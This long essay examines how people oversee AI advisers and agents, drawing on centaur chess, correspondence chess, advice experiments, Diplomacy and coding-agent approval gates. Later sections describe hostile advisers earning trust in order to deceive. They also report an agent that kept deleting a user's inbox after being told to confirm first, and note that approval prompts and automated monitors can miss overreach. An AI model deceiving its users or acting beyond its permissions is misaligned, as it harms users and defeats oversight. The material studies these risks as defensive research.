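If Berger and colleagues are right, the value of a person's final say depends partly on whether she finds out how her overrides turned out. In many jobs, she doesn't. A bail judge who detains a defendant against the algorithm's advice never learns whether he would have come back to court, and few of the patients in the embolism study had a follow-up scan. An adjuster is likely to hear about a wrongly refused claim, because the owner complains, but homeowners rarely report that they were paid too much. She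 could become good at catching wrongful refusals while learning almost nothing about overpayments.

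## Chess players who consult engines: tournament results from 1998 to 2026

Chess gives people better feedback on their overrides than most jobs do, because every game has a result and a stronger program can later check every move. An *engine* is a program that evaluates positions and recommends moves. For about two decades, players have had advice from engines that outplay any human. A *centaur* is a player who consults engines during a game and then chooses the move.

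Centaur chess is an advisory design, because the engine cannot play moves itself. Engine tournaments are closer to full delegation, because a person selects and adjusts a program beforehand and the program then plays the whole game. Many of the same people also play ordinary chess without help, so it is possible to compare their results under each arrangement.

### What a centaur does

Players start with the opening, where they can search databases of millions of games for lines that an opponent has handled badly. Wolff Morrow described this to Nastasio (2018) in *Talking modern correspondence chess*. He was then ranked ninth in the United States at correspondence chess, where a game can last months or years. If an opponent has always played the same defence, Morrow looks for variations that nobody has properly tested against it. He also avoids openings that allow Black an easy draw.

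During the game, the player decides which lines the engine should examine. An engine searches a tree of continuations that grows too fast to search completely. With only three plausible moves per turn, ten turns lead to 59,049 positions and twenty lead to about 3.5 billion. The engine therefore mostly searches lines that look good early. A player can enter an idea that the engine has ranked low, go ten moves down that line and start a new search there. If the position is good, the player works backwards to see whether the opponent could have avoided it. Morrow keeps notes in which he sorts candidate moves by piece, so that he also checks moves that he hadn't thought of and the engine hadn't suggested.

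When two engines recommend different moves, a player can have each engine analyse the other's choice and see whether their evaluations converge. In *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that this was usually the human's main job, more than adding any chess judgment of their own. Engines then became so strong that this was no longer useful. As an example of what has replaced it, Cowen cites a program that combines up to ten systems, each trained for a different strategy, and switches between them. It played better than AlphaZero, the DeepMind program it was built from.

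Players also have to divide their time. In a one-hour game, spending five minutes on one move leaves less for the rest. In correspondence chess, playing more games at once leaves less time for each. Morrow admits that when he plays too many, he starts copying the engine, much as an overloaded superior signs whatever subordinates propose. When he has time, he says, he does not always choose the engine's top-rated move.

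### Advanced Chess and freestyle

World champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in May 1997. He then proposed Advanced Chess, a form of the game in which people play with the help of computers. The first match took place in León, Spain, in June 1998, between Kasparov and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5. In two of the six games they could consult a database of past games, and in the other four only the engine. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov said afterwards that in Advanced Chess a game is over once someone has a winning position, because a player with an engine is unlikely to fail to win from there.

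León hosted more of these events until 2002, all for elite players on equal computers. *Freestyle* chess let anyone enter from home, alone or in a team, with any hardware and any number of engines. The largest series was the PAL/CSS tournaments, eight events between 2005 and 2008 with total prizes of 132,000 euros.

Two American amateurs won the first freestyle chess tournament, in which players could consult engines, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) quotes Kasparov, who credited the pair's skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions, which made up for the grandmasters' better understanding of chess. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

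A single tournament is weak evidence for this famous conclusion, because an explanation found afterwards will usually fit the winner. The later events give it some further support. An entry built around Hydra, a specialised chess machine, won the second. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won two of the others. Anson Williams, who won the seventh, had been rated 1,600, according to a reader's comment on Nastasio's interview. That is roughly the level of a competent club player. These winners knew a great deal about engines, but it is hard to tell how much of their success came from that knowledge and how much from better equipment.

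### Freestyle teams and engines alone

Beating other centaurs doesn't show that a centaur plays better than an engine alone, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan had a later engine grade the moves of both. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) defines a performance as one entrant's games in a tournament, or a segment of about ten games from a longer engine match, with at least 100 moves to analyse. It compares 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Of those 849, 425 came from computer tournaments and 424 from matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines against one another.

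Regan ranked all the performances by how often the player's move matched the top choice of Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013. Freestyle teams made up half of the sample, so they would have taken about 50 of the top 100 places if they and the engines had played equally well. They took 85, including eight of the top ten.

Regan also ranked the performances by average error, which is how much worse the player's moves were than Stockfish's, in pawns. The freestyle teams did not quite reach parity on this measure or on a version that adjusts for players making larger errors when one side is already ahead.

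Agreement with Stockfish and average error can rank players differently because agreement treats all other moves alike, whether they are almost as good or lose the game. Suppose a team matches Stockfish on 70 moves out of 100 and loses an average of 0.10 pawns on each of the other 30. Its average error is 0.03 pawns per move. An engine that matches on only 60 moves but loses an average of 0.05 pawns on each of the other 40 has a lower average error, 0.02 pawns per move, even though it agrees with Stockfish less often.

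In the real data, freestyle teams fell behind engines because of the CEGT matches. Engines in those matches had much lower errors than engines in the other computer tournaments and took many of the top places. Their games were also somewhat longer than the freestyle games, which may have helped. Whether centaurs were ahead in 2005–2008 therefore depends partly on which engine games they are compared with.

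The results also depend on which engine is used to evaluate the moves. An earlier version of the study used Rybka 3, although many freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka. An engine related to a team's own is likely to rate its moves highly, so Regan switched to Stockfish 4, which in those years existed only as its ancestor, Glaurung. The switch reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because strong engines tend to recommend the same moves. A team that plays whatever several engines agree on will probably match another engine often, even if its members add nothing else.

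The grading may also be biased against the human contribution, because Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players had. Regan argues that searches this short can still measure the general quality of play. But if a team found a plan too long for Stockfish to see in that time, the grading would count the team's best move as an error.

The comparison also cannot separate the players' contribution from that of their equipment, since a freestyle team could run several engines on several computers. It does suggest the teams were at least competitive with the engines of their day. That had probably changed by 2017, when an engine won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best human-engine team came third.

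### The same players with and without engines

Krakowski and colleagues studied whether being good at chess helps a centaur. They identified 112 people who had played in official centaur or engine tournaments, then collected their ordinary tournament games from 2000 to 2017. The whole sample covers 3,281 tournaments. The players' average rating was slightly above 1,800, close to the worldwide average for rated players, while their engines averaged 3,155 on a separate scale for machines.

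They estimated how a player's rating affected the odds of winning rather than drawing, and of losing rather than drawing, after accounting for the opponent's rating, the colour of the pieces, the time limit and other factors. In this model, each extra rating point multiplies the odds by *e* to the power of *b*, where *b* is the coefficient for the player's rating.

| | Ordinary chess | Centaur chess | Engine chess |
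|---|---|---|---|
| Games analysed | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Effect of player's rating on winning | 0.0048 (*p* < 0.001) | 0.0001 (*p* = 0.80) | −0.0208 (*p* = 0.60) |
| Effect of player's rating on losing | −0.0040 (*p* < 0.001) | −0.0009 (*p* = 0.04) | −0.0273 (*p* = 0.78) |

In ordinary chess, 100 extra rating points multiply the odds of winning rather than drawing by about 1.6. In centaur chess, the multiplier is 1.01, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Higher-rated centaurs were still slightly less likely to lose. Krakowski and colleagues call this effect negligible, but their estimate is per rating point. For a player 183 points stronger (one standard deviation in their data), the chance of losing falls by about two percentage points, compared with 16 in ordinary chess.

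The engine's rating made no detectable difference to results. Anyone could download a top engine free or for about $60, so few players gained a lasting advantage from the software. The engines mainly prevented mistakes. Unusually bad moves were 16% as common in centaur games, where players consult engines, as in ordinary games, and unusually good moves were 42% as common.

Some players were consistently better than others as centaurs, the term for players who consult engines. Krakowski and colleagues measured centaur skill from each player's earlier results in centaur events, and this measure predicted later wins (coefficient 0.0216, *p* = 0.0001). A player one standard deviation better on it was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win. The number of centaur games someone had played didn't predict results, so the measure seems to capture more than experience.

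They then found no clear relationship between this skill and ordinary chess rating in centaur events (−0.0331, *p* = 0.34). The paper's summary describes the new skills as "unrelated, or even negatively related" to traditional ones, but the negative result comes from engine events, where nobody chooses moves during the game. That result is based on 84 games and is just short of the usual threshold for significance (−0.0602, *p* = 0.063). The method also follows each player over time, so it measures whether people became better or worse centaurs as their own rating changed. The game results in the table are more direct evidence on whether strong players make better centaurs.

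Strong players may have stayed away from centaur events, where the average rating fell from 2,462 in 2005, around grandmaster level, to 1,928 in 2014. Krakowski and colleagues think the strong players left because their skill no longer gave them an advantage. They repeated their analysis on centaur games from 2005–2008, before most of this decline, and got similar results.

The winners' backgrounds fit this account. Krakowski and colleagues traced 12 of the 20 people who won centaur or engine tournaments. Ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering and worked in one of those fields. Only six had an official chess rating, and their ratings averaged 1,994.

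These findings complicate Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that, for decisions in general, people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust a machine. This may be true only when the person is roughly as good as the machine. If the engine is far stronger than both a club player and a grandmaster, neither can spot its rare errors just by looking at the board. To find them, a player has to test the engine by exploring other lines or running other engines, which a software engineer may do better than a grandmaster.

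It is less clear what the better centaurs did. The analysis controlled for the engine's rating and type, but not for the computer's speed or the hours a player put in, either of which could make someone look consistently skilled. Krakowski and colleagues also looked for an explanation of how people add value in engine tournaments but found none, perhaps because players keep their settings secret.

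### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

Correspondence chess is the largest surviving form of centaur play. Players have 50 days for every ten moves. Under the rules of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF, 2026), they "must decide their own moves" but may first consult engines, books, databases and endgame tables. They may not consult other people, except teammates in a team event.

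This rule gives the player formal authority but can't ensure real authority, because someone who copies the engine's first choice every time has also, in a sense, decided each move, and the server records only the move. The player's judgment no longer matters once seven or fewer pieces remain, because computers have already worked out the result with perfect play and either player can claim it from the server.

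Wins have become rare in top-level correspondence chess. The American correspondence league CCLA has published the results of the first 32 world championship finals. In the first, which began in 1950, 63 of 85 games had a winner. The table shows selected later finals, all with 136 games except possibly the current one. The last two rows come from the federation's reports.

| Final | Played | Games with a winner | Share |
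|---|---|---|---|
| 13th | 1989–1998 | 70 | 51% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 62 | 46% |
| 22nd | 2007–2010 | 56 | 41% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 35 | 26% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 24 | 18% |
| 28th | 2013–2017 | 20 | 15% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 9 | 7% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 15 | 11% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 17 | 13% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 10 | 7% |
| 34th | From December 2024 | None so far | 0% |

By the 29th final, even the player who finished last of 17 drew 13 games and lost three, according to ICCF's official crosstable, *World Championship 29 Final*.

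The small recovery after the 30th final is misleading. In the 32nd, one player lost 13 of his 16 games, which leaves four decisive games among everyone else. A US Chess forum member ran a couple of those losses through Stockfish and found that the final positions were even, which suggests the player stopped playing rather than being outplayed (*USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*). Jon Edwards won the title with two wins. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he attributes one of them to a clerical error. The other reportedly came against an opponent who quit the tournament.

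*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins in the 33rd final. All ten wins resulted from the sudden death of the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, not from better play. Six of his opponents had already drawn with him. The other ten each received a win for their unfinished game and shared the world title. Under the 2026 rules, officials will usually judge such games on the position reached.

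The 34th final looks the same so far. On August 23, 2026, Tani (2026) reported in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of the games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws". The remaining games are slightly more likely to produce a winner, because balanced games end early and a player with an advantage has a reason to keep going. The 35th final should begin in the second or third quarter of 2027. Entries for the championship's preliminary round rose by 23% in 2026 despite the draws.

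The federation is trying to make wins possible again. In November 2025, players in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025) discussed a new high-level tournament with imposed openings. The idea comes from engine competitions, where organisers choose unbalanced openings because the engines would otherwise draw too often. One participant, Harvey Williamson, expected 99% of the games to have a winner. The 2026 rules also create a world championship in Chess 960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, making most opening preparation useless.

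Games from imposed openings are informative about skill when two players get the same position and only one of them wins it, or only one defends it. A decisive result alone would not necessarily show skill, because if the opening gives White a winning advantage, White should win whoever is playing.

### Whether the human still adds anything

Edwards believes that until recently people could add something to the engines' analysis, and gives examples from his own games. In one, a published opening guide and the engines of the time recommended a move that left White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that the extra pawn was worthless because Black could block the position and draw. He chose a different move, which led to an endgame he judged to be winning, and won it more than 50 moves later. The engines had not searched far enough ahead to detect the difference.

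In Edwards's third example, a game against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final, he wanted to force Black to advance a single pawn three squares, after which he expected to win. He spent 37 moves getting it to advance once. Forcing the next advance would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed Osipov to claim a draw, so Edwards tried another plan and drew after 119 moves. He thinks that neural-network engines have closed off most other ways of winning, and that slow manoeuvres like this may be people's main remaining hope.

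Morrow went further in 2018, saying that copying an engine on a powerful computer could earn someone a fairly decent rating but would not take them to the top. He had used the same computer since 2008, which is some evidence that hardware alone doesn't determine results. He also predicted that within 25 years a cautious player with a good database and the strongest engine would effectively never lose. The world final reached that point about seven years later.

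Others say the important differences are computing power and care. One reader of Morrow's interview called chess knowledge "largely irrelevant" to centaur play. Another thought Morrow was good at working through many computer lines but brought no chess ability, and added that data science was the more valuable skill. Krakowski and colleagues' results support these critics on chess knowledge. They don't support the view that the person is irrelevant, because a person also contributes by choosing which lines to test and checking them patiently.

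The results of recent finals do not show whether people still improve on their engines' moves. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake. If so, two players who avoid such mistakes will draw, whether both simply follow their engines or both correct them. Human improvements may also be real but too small to turn a draw into a win.

A final could reveal little about whether a person improves an engine's results. Suppose an engine makes a losing move once in 10,000 moves and a game lasts 50 moves. Playing alone, it would lose one game in 200. A person who caught every such error and introduced none would turn that loss into a draw, gaining half a point in 200 games. Because a finalist plays only 16 games, even this perfect supervisor would go through 12 finals, on average, before affecting the score.

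Under the override condition, a person advised by such an engine must also almost never spoil a good move. In the last two completed finals, the known causes of decisive games include a mistyped move, an apparent withdrawal and a death. None of these could happen to an engine playing by itself, although engines do have technical failures. Human involvement may now make results slightly worse.

A fair test would match players who consult engines against the same engines playing alone, with the same hardware and time per move, from starting positions difficult enough to produce wins and losses. World finals include no such comparison group. Some experiments have instead altered the advice players receive and observed which recommendations they reject.

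### Engines before the game, but not during it

FIDE, the international chess federation, forbids players to consult an engine during over-the-board games, in which opponents sit facing each other. Players use engines heavily before games to prepare openings and afterwards to find their mistakes.

The ban keeps the results dependent on human skill. Among the 112 players whom Krakowski and colleagues followed, 61% of ordinary games had a winner. Wins are rarer among the very best players. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75% of the games in the first world championship match, in 1886, had a winner, compared with under 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. It attributes the drop to players making far fewer mistakes. Even the share in Carlsen's matches is much larger than in recent correspondence finals.

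The ban exists because the contest is meant to find out which person plays better, and advice would defeat that purpose even though almost every player would choose better moves with an engine. Organisers can enforce a ban by watching players in a tournament hall, but nobody can check what a correspondence player runs at home. Morrow prefers federation events for this reason, and says that websites which ban engines in correspondence games are full of people who use them anyway.

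Engines still influence the early moves through players' preparation. A grandmaster may play the first 20 moves from memory, following analysis that an engine produced the week before. The player has chosen the line but may not have worked out the moves. Once the opponent does something unexpected, the player has to judge the position alone.

Some of this preparation comes from centaurs. Morrow says he has seen grandmasters win with ideas from correspondence games and then get the credit for inventing them. But these ideas help only players who have found and remember them. In a 2017 correspondence game, Edwards won with a new twelfth move he had thought of himself and confirmed with a computer. A month after the game ended, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position over the board and played a different move.

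## Experiments that vary the advice given to players

Unlike tournaments, experiments can change the advice a player gets while keeping the rest of the game the same. Researchers have varied which move an adviser recommends, whether it is honest, and how often it advises the player.

### When the best move is bad advice

An engine rates a move by what happens if both sides play well afterwards. This rating can mislead a player who gets advice on one move and then has to continue alone.

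Suppose move A wins by force, but only if the player finds five difficult moves in a row, and any mistake loses the game. Move B leads to a simple position that is a draw with perfect play. An engine scores A as one point and B as half a point. A club player who finds each difficult move with probability 0.8 finds all five about 33% of the time, so A is worth 0.33 points to her. If she usually wins 30% of positions like B, draws 50% and loses 20%, B is worth 0.55. She should play A only if she finds each difficult move at least about 89% of the time.

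In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) built an adviser that takes this into account. They trained a neural network on 256 million positions from online games to predict a player's next move and the game's result, given the player's rating. Let *V*(*s*) be the score the player can expect from position *s* without advice, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) the score she can expect if she plays move *a* and then continues by herself. The adviser recommends the move with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*). The gain from advising her is *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*), so an adviser limited to one recommendation per game should wait for the position where this gain is largest. That is hard because the later positions can't be known in advance.

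They first tested the method in simulation, on 500,000 positions from games by players rated 800 to 2400. The network played out the rest of each game after the player's actual move, after Stockfish's choice and after the value-aware choice. Value-aware advice did best at every rating. Its lead over Stockfish's advice was more than two percentage points for players rated 800 but only about 0.3 points at 2400. The lead shrinks because strong players are more likely to find the follow-up moves that Stockfish's choice depends on.

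The advantage of value-aware advice also shrank when the adviser stepped in more often. For players rated 800, it was still better when the adviser chose up to half of the moves, but for players rated 2400 the limit was about 5% of moves. Above these limits, Stockfish's advice was better. In the example, move A is worth a full point to a player who will also be told the five difficult moves.

These simulations are biased towards the method, because the same network made the predictions and played the part of the human. Narayanan and colleagues therefore recruited 20 people through local chess clubs, who played 600 fast games against the network. Each game began just after a move chosen by Stockfish, the value-aware method or an ordinary human standard. Detecting the average difference could have taken tens of thousands of games, so they used only positions where the simulations predicted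 that the value-aware move would do at least 20 points better than the alternatives.

Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after value-aware moves than after either alternative, with a gap of over 35 points among the weakest players. For the strongest players, value-aware moves did no better than Stockfish's, despite the predicted 20-point lead. The network may underestimate how well strong players follow up an engine's move. Choosing the positions with the largest predicted gains also tends to favor those where the prediction is too high.

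The study shows that an engine's best move can be much worse for a weak player in some positions, but following it does little harm on average. It doesn't show whether players would accept better-suited advice, because they took over only after the advised move had been played. Some of the benefit of such advice may come from the opponent's weaknesses, since the simulated opponent had the same rating as the player and could fall into traps that a stronger one would avoid.

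This complicates the override condition, which treats each recommendation as right or wrong in itself. When a decision is one of a series, the same recommendation can be right for one person and wrong for another. A club player who rejects Stockfish's move because she doesn't understand the resulting position may be choosing well, even though a study that grades moves with an engine would count this as an error.

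*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) defines augmentation as a gain over the person alone, and synergy as a gain over whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. Only seven of the 84 recent chess studies it classified evaluated synergy or complementarity between people and AI. The value-aware study measures augmentation. Stockfish would almost certainly have outscored every group if it had finished the games itself.

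### A human-like network and an engine as a team

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) measured synergy by replacing the human with a network. The team consisted of Maia, which learned only from human games and imitates a player rated about 1900, and Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. When they chose different moves, a third program, the manager, picked one of the two. The human in a centaur team both suggests moves and decides whose suggestion to follow, so separating these jobs makes it possible to study the decision by itself.

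In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong, and neither looked ahead. Each version of the team played 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish. A win counted as one point and a draw as half a point.

| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team, choosing at random | Between the two |
| Team, managed by a strong engine | 0.48 to 0.50 |
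| Team, managed by a network trained on the team's results | 0.54 |
| Team, managed by a program that could simulate the opponent's replies | 0.80 |

The random team gained nothing from having two members, so the improvement came from following the right member in the right positions. The good managers reduced what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss.

The strong engine was a surprisingly poor manager. At its deepest setting, it would have scored 0.94 playing the games itself, but as a manager it never raised the team's score above about 0.50. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest this was because the engine rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game, when Maia and Leela would actually play it. The same explanation applies to Stockfish's advice to weak players.

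The trained manager was given the position but not the two suggested moves. It learned from the results of earlier games which partner to follow in which kinds of position, and it scored 14 points more per 100 games than Maia alone. It also learned some chess, since it focused more on pieces under attack, but knowing its partners' weaknesses seems to have mattered more than playing well. This fits the tournament evidence that skill at chess does little to make someone a good centaur.

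Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired the same Maia with three successively stronger versions of Leela, against stronger opponents. Both the engine and the trained manager still improved on Leela alone with the first version, but not with the other two. The manager that could simulate the opponent's replies continued to improve on Leela, though it rarely chose Maia's move. Maia could therefore still help in a few important positions, but a realistic manager couldn't tell which ones.

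Even this probably overstates how much Maia's human-like play contributed, because a manager with access to each option's outcome benefits from almost any second option. On the other hand, Maia is a limited stand-in for a correspondence player, who can spend days testing a line before deciding.

### Advisers who may want the player to lose

An adviser can also work against the person it advises. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed using chess to study whether people could safely use the advice of a very capable oracle whose aims they couldn't verify. An oracle here is an AI that can only send and receive messages, so it is strictly advisory.

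In one proposed experiment, a chess player receives an adviser who is far better at the game. The adviser is either friendly and wants her to win, or hostile and wants her to lose. She knows the probability of each but not which type she has. Suppose she wins half her games alone, 95% if she always follows a friendly adviser and 5% if she always follows a hostile one. If one adviser in three is friendly, following every recommendation wins only 35% of games, so she would do better to ignore them all. The question is whether she could do better still by following only some of the advice.

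Miller and colleagues suggested training the player and both kinds of adviser together, using the self-play methods that produced AlphaZero. Researchers could then vary how likely the adviser is to be friendly and find the point below which the player ignores the advice. It would be a worse sign if she ignored any adviser with less than a 40% chance of being friendly than if she did so only below 20%. To check whether advice affects her choice, researchers would have her pick a move first, then let her change it only to one that the adviser suggested.

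To earn a player's trust, a friendly adviser has to give advice that a hostile one wouldn't, and the paper uses a game with doors to show when this is possible. For example, one door might hide $100, another $10, and the rest nothing. The player opens two doors and gets advice before each. If the first recommendation leads to the $100, she can trust the second, because a hostile adviser wouldn't give away $100 just to keep her from winning $10.

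Now suppose that one door costs her $1,000 if she opens it second. A hostile adviser would give away $100 to gain the trust it needs to get her to open that door. Good advice on the first door therefore no longer shows whether her adviser is friendly or hostile, and a friendly adviser cannot prove that it is friendly. A record of good advice on small matters is weak evidence about a decision with much higher stakes.

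In chess, a hostile adviser would have to recommend moves that look good and fail only later. This is risky for the adviser, because the good moves it recommends to build trust may leave the player in a position she can win alone. A friendly adviser may have to recommend weaker moves that the player can understand, because some of the best moves look strange. Miller and colleagues warn that beating a dishonest chess adviser could make developers overconfident about handling a more general AI, which might also manipulate people in ways that chess doesn't allow.

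People later tried a small version of this with human advisers. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a game in which a weak player had three advisers, one honest and two secretly trying to make him lose. The player was rated roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers 1500 to 1600. His opponent was a chess program that Zane, the honest adviser, estimated at 1200 to 1300. The player and advisers discussed the moves in a group chat for about two and a half hours.

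The player won, but afterwards he assigned a 70% probability to one of the liars being the honest adviser. He had judged each move on its merits, avoided risky positions and treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal. He thought he had played better than he would have alone, and that evaluating suggestions was easier than coming up with them.

The win is weak evidence that the player could resist deception. The liar he trusted had planned to give good advice first and betray him later, but the opponent played so badly that the game ended before the plan could play out. This liar once made up a threat to the player's queen to talk him out of a move that Zane had recommended. An engine later showed that the threat was real, so the lie had saved him from a serious mistake. Near the end, Zane recommended a strong move that gave up a pawn, but the player rejected it because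 it looked too suspicious.

A beginner lost the second game, in which he had three advisers rated about 1900 on Chess.com. He hadn't realised that two of them were lying, and chess notation confused him. One of the liars urged him to capture a rook. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, but time was short, so the beginner took the rook and lost his queen. The advisers could explain only a move or two ahead before he lost track, which made it harder for the honest one to prove a point. Zane later wrote in a comment on *Deception Chess* that he had organised only these two games.

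A follow-up post, *AI debate*, asked readers to choose between moves defended by an honest and a dishonest "AI", both written by the same person. In one position, a reader who rated himself at about 1450 questioned both, decided with 75% confidence that the dishonest one was honest, and played its losing move. He had not asked the honest one about the claim that move depended on. In the other position, three readers all preferred the dishonest side's move, which was only slightly worse than the honest side's. One of them had leaned towards the honest side until its analysis became too long to check, which made it seem deceptive.

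These results are anecdotal, but they illustrate a limit of the protection Aghion and Tirole describe, which is to insist on evidence one can check. A player who does so will also reject good advice when the true reason for a move is too long for her to follow.

### Novices and veterans in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate, then write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned Cicero, an AI that plays the game at a very high level, into an adviser. In 12 games with 41 human players, they randomly assigned each player, each turn, to receive suggested moves, suggested messages to other players, both or neither. The adviser updated its suggestions as the player negotiated.

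| | Novices | Veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested moves accepted | 32.6% of 872 | 6.4% of 2,807 |
| Suggested messages accepted | 6.3% of 1,413 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

Players tended to gain slightly more territory in turns when they received both kinds of advice, and slightly less when they received only messages or no advice. In five games in which novices who had never played before received both kinds, only one novice was eliminated, and the others finished with more territory than they started with. Usually three or four of the seven players in a game are eliminated.

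Acceptance rates understate the influence of this advice. Players often rewrote a suggested message in their own words, and Gu and colleagues conclude that reading advice can help someone who doesn't follow it. But the effects on territory were small. Assigning advice turn by turn also makes them hard to measure, because an alliance formed with advice in one turn may gain the player territory in a later turn without it.

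Veterans may have had good reasons to reject most of the suggestions. The adviser sometimes recommended attacking a country the player was trying to ally with. Such a move might fit how Cicero would play the rest of the game but not the player's plan, much as Stockfish's best move may not suit a club player.

### Advice only when it is likely to help

Another option is to withhold advice that would probably make a person's decision worse. Noti and Chen tested this outside games in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022). They asked 1,096 online workers to estimate how likely each of 50 criminal defendants was to violate the terms of pretrial release. Participants first gave their own estimate, and some then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise theirs.

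A new, second program determined whether the person saw the algorithm's estimate. It was trained on 6,250 earlier predictions to identify when the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person. The scores below are one minus the squared error, averaged over all predictions. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
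| At random | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.770 |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Whenever it really was more accurate | 0.825 |

Selective advice beat constant advice by a small but statistically significant margin, even though it showed participants the algorithm's estimate in only 37% of cases. Participants with selective advice still did slightly worse than the algorithm alone on this measure, but slightly better on one that didn't square the errors. The last row shows an upper limit that no real system could reach, because the program that chose when to advise used data on what each defendant had actually done.

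Participants were also more likely to follow advice when it was rarer. They adopted the algorithm's exact estimate 74% of the time when advice was selective and 31% when it was constant. The rate was 68% when advice came at random, so the better quality of the selected advice can't fully explain the difference. Within the random group, people who happened to see more advice followed it less. Noti and Chen call this a *scarcity effect*, though they can't say what causes it.

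Constant advice also made people's own first estimates more like the algorithm's. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped choosing zero themselves. People who received no advice chose zero in 10.5% of cases, and were more accurate than usual when they did. Those who received selective advice kept this strength, choosing zero in 11% of cases.

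Whether selective advice improved decisions depends on which errors matter most. If every estimate above 30% counts as high risk, then among defendants who did not break the terms, selective advice reduced the share wrongly classed as high risk from 38% under constant advice to 23%. But among those who did break the terms, it raised the share wrongly classed as low risk from 42% to 51%. The participants were not judges, and their answers did not affect whether anyone went to jail.

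A person who receives selective advice still makes every decision, but a program controls when she sees the advice. In this experiment, the program wrongly showed or withheld it in 26% of cases. Selective advice also doesn't save her any work, because she has to make her own estimate before the program can assess whether she needs help.

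## Approving each action before it happens

Unlike an AI that only advises, an AI agent can act by itself, so developers often add an *approval gate*, software that holds a proposed action until a person allows it. How well the gate protects the person depends on what she can see when a request arrives and how many requests she has to answer.

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which edit files, run commands, and can prompt a developer for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

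### From proposal to action

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and it can exist on her own computer, on a server she shares with colleagues, or on both. The agent lists the branches on the server, selects those whose names fit a pattern and proposes a command to delete them. The developer may have meant only the branches on her own computer. This example comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapts it from the company's incident log. Anthropic makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code.

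Before an agent's command runs, the software around the agent checks it against a set of rules. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, usually go ahead without approval, while others pause the run until a person approves them. Toolkits for building agents include this pause as a built-in feature. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that the hard part is deciding which actions to stop.

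The pause for approval has to be built into the software, because a model may not follow an instruction to wait. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Users can also weaken a working approval gate. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules permitted almost anything, for instance by allowing any Python program to run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode with no permission prompts.

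If the run does pause, the developer sees a prompt that often contains little more than the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

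Even a full description of an action is sometimes not enough to judge it by. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie outside the action. An agent might copy customer records into a folder in the morning and make the folder public in the afternoon. A developer could reasonably approve either step if she had forgotten the other or never seen it.

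The approver is in the weakest position when she sees only the agent's own account. If the agent describes its command as "removing branches nobody uses", she is relying on the same judgment she is supposed to check. Anthropic faced this problem when it built an automated checker to stand in for the human approver. It showed the checker only the user's messages and the agent's actions, leaving out the agent's explanations and tool results. When the developers included the explanations and tool results, the checker became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When they removed the user's messages as well, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

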